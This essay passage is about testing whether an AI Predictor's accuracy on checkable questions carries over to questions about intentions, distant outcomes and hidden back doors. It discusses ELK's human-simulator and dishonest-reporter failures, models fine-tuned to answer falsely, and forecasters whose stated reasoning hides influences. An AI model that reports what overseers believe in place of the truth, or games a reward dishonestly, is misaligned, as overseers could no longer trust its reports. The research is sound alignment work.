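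Parulekar and Liu also tested a new method that breaks a rare event into more common steps. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, generates variations on them, and repeats. If a tenth of the activations pass each of seven steps, the estimated probability is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. This method was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from token to token. Some estimates were far too low because it assumed the wrong distribution of activations.

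The ranking depended on the penalty for underestimating. When the penalties for underestimating and overestimating were about equal (α = 1.5), the new method did better on two of the three models and roughly tied on the other. When the penalty for underestimating was much larger (α = 2), recombination did better because it tended to overestimate. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer the more biased method, but an operator who had to investigate every alarm might not.

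Newer work studies more realistic harms. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues for estimating how often a model gives unsafe answers. The method alters the model's activations to make such answers more common, then corrects for the alteration. This takes far fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly.

An evaluator might use such methods to estimate how often a Predictor assigns a very low risk to a dangerous action. Unlike a disaster, a Predictor's answer can be generated as many times as the evaluator needs. But checking whether a risk estimate is too low requires knowing the real risk, whereas a computer can instantly check whether a model's top prediction is a particular token. The evaluator could therefore search only among actions whose dangers people already understand.

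## From questions that can be checked to questions that cannot

If a rare disaster happens, people will usually notice it. For other questions, evaluators get no reliable answer before someone has to act on the Predictor's probability. Some of these questions concern hidden intentions, such as whether a contractor who shredded records meant to defraud a client. Investigators might get a confession or a denial, but either would come from the person whose honesty is in doubt. Others concern distant outcomes, such as how far the sea will rise by 2150. Still others have answers that no human can verify, such as whether a huge program written by an AI contains a back door too subtle for any reviewer to recognise.

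Bengio and colleagues make this distinction somewhat differently. In their formal model, a statement is observable if it has some chance of ever entering the dataset, or if its truth follows from statements that do. A statement about the sea level in 2150 is therefore observable, but one about a person's intention is not. An evaluator who has to approve a guardrail this year cannot use either as a test.

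### The case for carry-over

The main reason to expect a good record on checkable questions to carry over to uncheckable ones is that the same network answers both and is designed to use the same knowledge for both. Bengio and colleagues require future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones, so evidence from past records about how water expands as it warms would also shape the forecast for 2150. But this requirement applies to the exact posterior, P_n, and a trained network that only approximates P_n could still treat familiar and unfamiliar questions differently.

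Training is also meant to cover facts that nobody has observed. Whenever a record reports that someone claimed x, the Explainer has to include "x is true" among the possible explanations. The Predictor gives this statement a probability, which training adjusts according to how well the statement helps explain the data. If 30 papers call a compound toxic, the single hidden fact that it is toxic can explain all 30 claims. Without that fact, each claim needs a separate explanation. Bengio and colleagues expect explanations based on such facts to dominate once there is enough data, but they describe this as a premise that developers should test.

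Intentions also have observable consequences, which an evaluator can score. But good predictions of the consequences don't guarantee a good estimate of the intention. Here are two invented models of contractors:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors who intend fraud | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of shredding records, if they intend fraud | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of shredding records, if they don't | 5% | 10% |
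| All contractors who shred records | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Shredders who intend fraud | 57% | 5.7% |

Both models predict shredding equally well, so no amount of data on shredding can separate them, yet they differ by a factor of ten on the question that matters. If evaluators also recorded late invoices and offshore payments, and the three signs were independent among contractors with the same intention, they could usually work out the size of each group from how often each combination of signs occurs. They still wouldn't know whether the group the model calls "intends fraud" really does intend fraud, since it could be the contractors who are badly organised.

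### A definite answer that nobody can compute

The most formal step in the carry-over argument relies on claims that P_n is above or below some threshold, which are definitely true or false even when P_n is the probability of a hidden intention. Suppose the prior gives models A and B equal weight, and shredding is the only evidence. Then P_n gives a contractor who shredded records a 31% chance of having intended fraud, and "P_n is below 0.40" is true as a matter of arithmetic. Bengio and colleagues conclude that, with enough computation, the training objective pushes the Predictor to be right about such statements.

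This is correct, but it only concerns fidelity to P_n, which nobody can check on real questions because nobody can compute P_n. It also relies on the same unproved assumption as epistemic caution, that Q is close to P_n on nearly all the queries users send. Even if that assumption holds, the exceptions could all be questions about hidden intentions.

Simulated worlds and consistency checks can't show that the gap between Q and P_n is small on such questions, and asking the Predictor about its own accuracy doesn't help much either. If P_n is 0.31 and Q returns 0.03, the same network might assign a probability of 0.99 to "P_n is below 0.10", which is consistent with its first answer but also badly wrong.

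Even a correct 31% might not be very useful. It is the average of 57% and 5.7%, weighted by the prior, and more data of the same kind wouldn't change it, as with the two opposite drugs.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

The best-known argument against carry-over is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). Its example is an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions. Developers then train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's internal computations. The developers can train the reporter only on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answer.

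Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

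| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Still there | Still there |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | Gone | Still there |

Only the first two situations can appear in the training data with reliable labels, so the two reporters have identical loss. They also score the same when tested on more cases that people can judge. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

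The scientist AI's developers don't plan to train it on evaluators' answers, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly. But the network could still fail in a related way, if it learned to treat "x is true" as meaning "well-informed people would say x". The two interpretations give the same probability on most questions that anyone can check.

### Better data and other replies

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways of collecting data that would separate the two reporters. One is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then say what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, and an observer who checks only three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copied the observer would get the answer wrong in training, but one that simulated a person careful enough to check all 100 would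 get it right. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

AI assistants could teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network may find some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than any process of human-style science, even an automated one, so the predictor could stay ahead of what people can learn with the same amount of computation. They also consider searching directly for the world model that would let people make the best predictions. But that model may have no part that corresponds to "diamond", in which case people could label only the video. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

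Developers could instead try to favour the direct translator without new data. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator ignores most of that state. But a dishonest reporter can get the reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose which situation to describe, from those a person would consider possible.

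Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail. They don't claim that these counterexamples are likely, and they think it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly. But plausibility at first sight is a low standard for a guardrail against catastrophic harm.

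Bengio and colleagues claim to partly mitigate the problem. The Predictor's probabilities for the Explainer's statements feed into the final answer, so an explanation that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion should break the rules of probability somewhere and increase the training loss. They also argue that a hidden meaning for "x is true" would take more information to describe, because it would have to be more complicated to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and logical consequences across the whole dataset.

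This seems a good argument against arbitrary hidden meanings. It is less convincing against the reading "well-informed people would say x", which is simple to describe and also fits paraphrases, translations and most logical consequences. That reading differs from "x is true" mainly where measurements contradict what people believe, so the protection against it depends on how many such measurements the dataset contains. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy argument also doesn't rule out beliefs in the network that are never expressed in words.

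*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether training favours truth over consistent error. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. He compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of the wrong ones that his error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When the errors followed one false rule for each type of problem, the figure was 49%, so the model showed no preference for the truth.

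A different false rule, which corrupted only one step of each solution, lost slightly to the correct answer, which got 56%. Krestnikov also reports that both of his attempts to show that compression caused the preference failed. His models were tiny and had no independent measurements that could expose the false rule. A scientist AI would have such measurements for many subjects, but where it has only people's claims, the results are a reason not to count on training to filter out a mistake that everyone makes in the same way.

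### Evidence from language models

Hase and colleagues (2024) trained language models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones from the same kinds of exam. The models often did about as well as models trained on the hard questions. This is encouraging for carry-over, since developers may not need labels for the hardest cases. But people also knew the answers to the hard questions, so a model that had learned to report what experts believe would have passed too. The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish between the two reporters.

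Mallen and colleagues (2023) came closer to doing so by fine-tuning language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on cases where the models answered truthfully. These probes could usually recover the correct answer where the models answered falsely, even on harder questions, though with less success. The models had therefore kept a usable representation of the truth alongside the false answers. The same may not hold for a model that has only ever learned people's beliefs, because fine-tuning added these errors to models that could already answer the questions.

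In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) applied probes to forecasting. They mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to answer questions about news events and state its confidence. They trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether its answer would turn out to be correct, and did the same for two general models not trained for forecasting. The table compares expected calibration error (lower is better).

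| Model and questions | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster, familiar sources | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| Eternis-Forecaster, Sky Sports | 0.089 | 0.064 |
| Eternis-Forecaster, Al Jazeera | 0.178 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 |

The probe was better calibrated in every row, but its advantage shrank on the two unfamiliar news sources. On the familiar sources, it was no better than the stated confidence at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, both methods gave the correct one the higher number about 76% of the time. The probe's gain on these sources therefore came from the scale of its numbers, and an ordinary correction curve fitted to the same outcomes might have achieved much of it. In a separate test on unfamiliar mathematics problems, with a model already trained to state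 its confidence well, corrected stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe was still better at picking out the correct answers.

Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the prompt. In 460 cases this moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of those the model's written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. The probe's reading moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107 cases. Activations can thus reveal an influence that the written explanation leaves out. This matters for the study of hidden knowledge and for a design that relies on the Explainer's statements for auditing.

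These methods still require known answers. The probes were trained on questions that had already resolved, and training a probe for intentions would require a set of known intentions. If evaluators labelled the examples using their own judgement, the probe could just as easily find the model's representation of what evaluators believe.

### Evidence from people

Forecasters face the same problem when they estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated such risks, debated them, and answered questions about the next few years. The experts estimated much higher risks than the superforecasters, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap. If one group had done clearly better on the short-run questions, that would have been a reason to trust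 its long-run estimates more.

The institute's 2025 follow-up instead found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved, and that people's short-run accuracy was not significantly related to their long-run risk estimates. Short-run skill may still help with long-run questions. Nobody knows which long-run estimates are right, so the study could only test whether people who were more accurate in the short run gave higher or lower risk estimates.

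The lack of a relationship could also be partly due to noise, because a score based on a few dozen questions measures skill poorly. If skill has a true correlation of 0.3 with risk estimates but accounts for only a quarter of the variance in scores, the correlation between scores and risk estimates would be 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. A study of 150 people could easily miss a correlation that small.

Tetlock and colleagues (2023) studied forecasts old enough to check against what happened. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists had estimated the chances of slow-moving political changes up to 25 years ahead. The specialists were more accurate than the generalists about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not about which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with the length of the forecast on topics where specialists had no advantage in short-range forecasts.

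The last finding is the best evidence from human forecasters that short-run results can help predict long-run ones within the same topic. An evaluator could look for the same pattern in a Predictor by measuring, for each subject, how quickly its advantage over the base rate shrinks as the forecast horizon grows from one month to five years. But Tetlock and colleagues chose variables that rarely change, which gives long-range forecasters a better chance than they would have with, say, a new technology. They also studied only two topics, so the pattern might not hold in general.

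### Withholding a class of known answers

The strongest test currently available is to treat some checkable questions as if they were uncheckable. Developers would withhold a whole class of known answers from training and from every check they can see while building the system, then score the Predictor on that class at the end. The cyclone experiment did something similar with strong storms and exposed a failure that had not shown up in routine scores.

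Each kind of uncheckable question needs its own checkable substitute. For intentions, a separate team could run negotiations in which a random half of the participants have secret instructions to deceive. For distant outcomes, the team could train a Predictor only on records from before 1990 and ask it about 2020. For claims beyond human review, it could use programs with planted back doors, or mathematical statements that a computer can verify but the evaluators can't.

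The developers would have to remove both the answers and any indirect evidence of them, including later documents that mention or presuppose them. This generally means training from scratch, since nobody can reliably delete a subject from a finished network. The answers also have to stay hidden from anyone who chooses between versions, writes prompts or designs consistency checks. If the developers look at the results and then retrain, they need a new class of questions for the next test.

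Evaluators should record their own probabilities before anyone opens the answers, so that the truth can be separated from their beliefs. Suppose there are 1,000 claims, and the Predictor and the evaluators are on opposite sides of 0.5 on 150 of them. A system that simulated these evaluators perfectly would never have disagreed with them. If the Predictor and the evaluators each gave 0.8 to their own side on all 150 claims, and the Predictor's side was right on 110, the Brier scores on those claims would be 0.20 for the Predictor and 0.48 for the evaluators. That would be good evidence that the Predictor had information beyond the evaluators' beliefs. The claims should be selected by disagreement rather than by evaluator error, because a system that always contradicted the evaluators would look perfect on the claims they got wrong.

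A pass on the withheld class is good evidence about the questions that really can't be checked only if the class resembles them. For example, a paid participant told to deceive may behave quite differently from someone planning a real fraud. Testing several classes helps a little, but a Predictor that passed on ten classes drawn at random from all possible ones could still fail on up to about 26% of classes, at 95% confidence. And the ten wouldn't be a random draw, because somebody would have to be able to get the answers for each.

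The test also can't rule out every human simulator. It catches a system that reports what these evaluators believe, but not one that simulates the team that planted the back doors, since that system would find them all. Christiano and colleagues found the same gap in using a vault operator's answers. Computer-verified mathematics partly closes the gap because no person needs to know the answer in advance, but success in mathematics might not carry over to a back door that no human could have designed.
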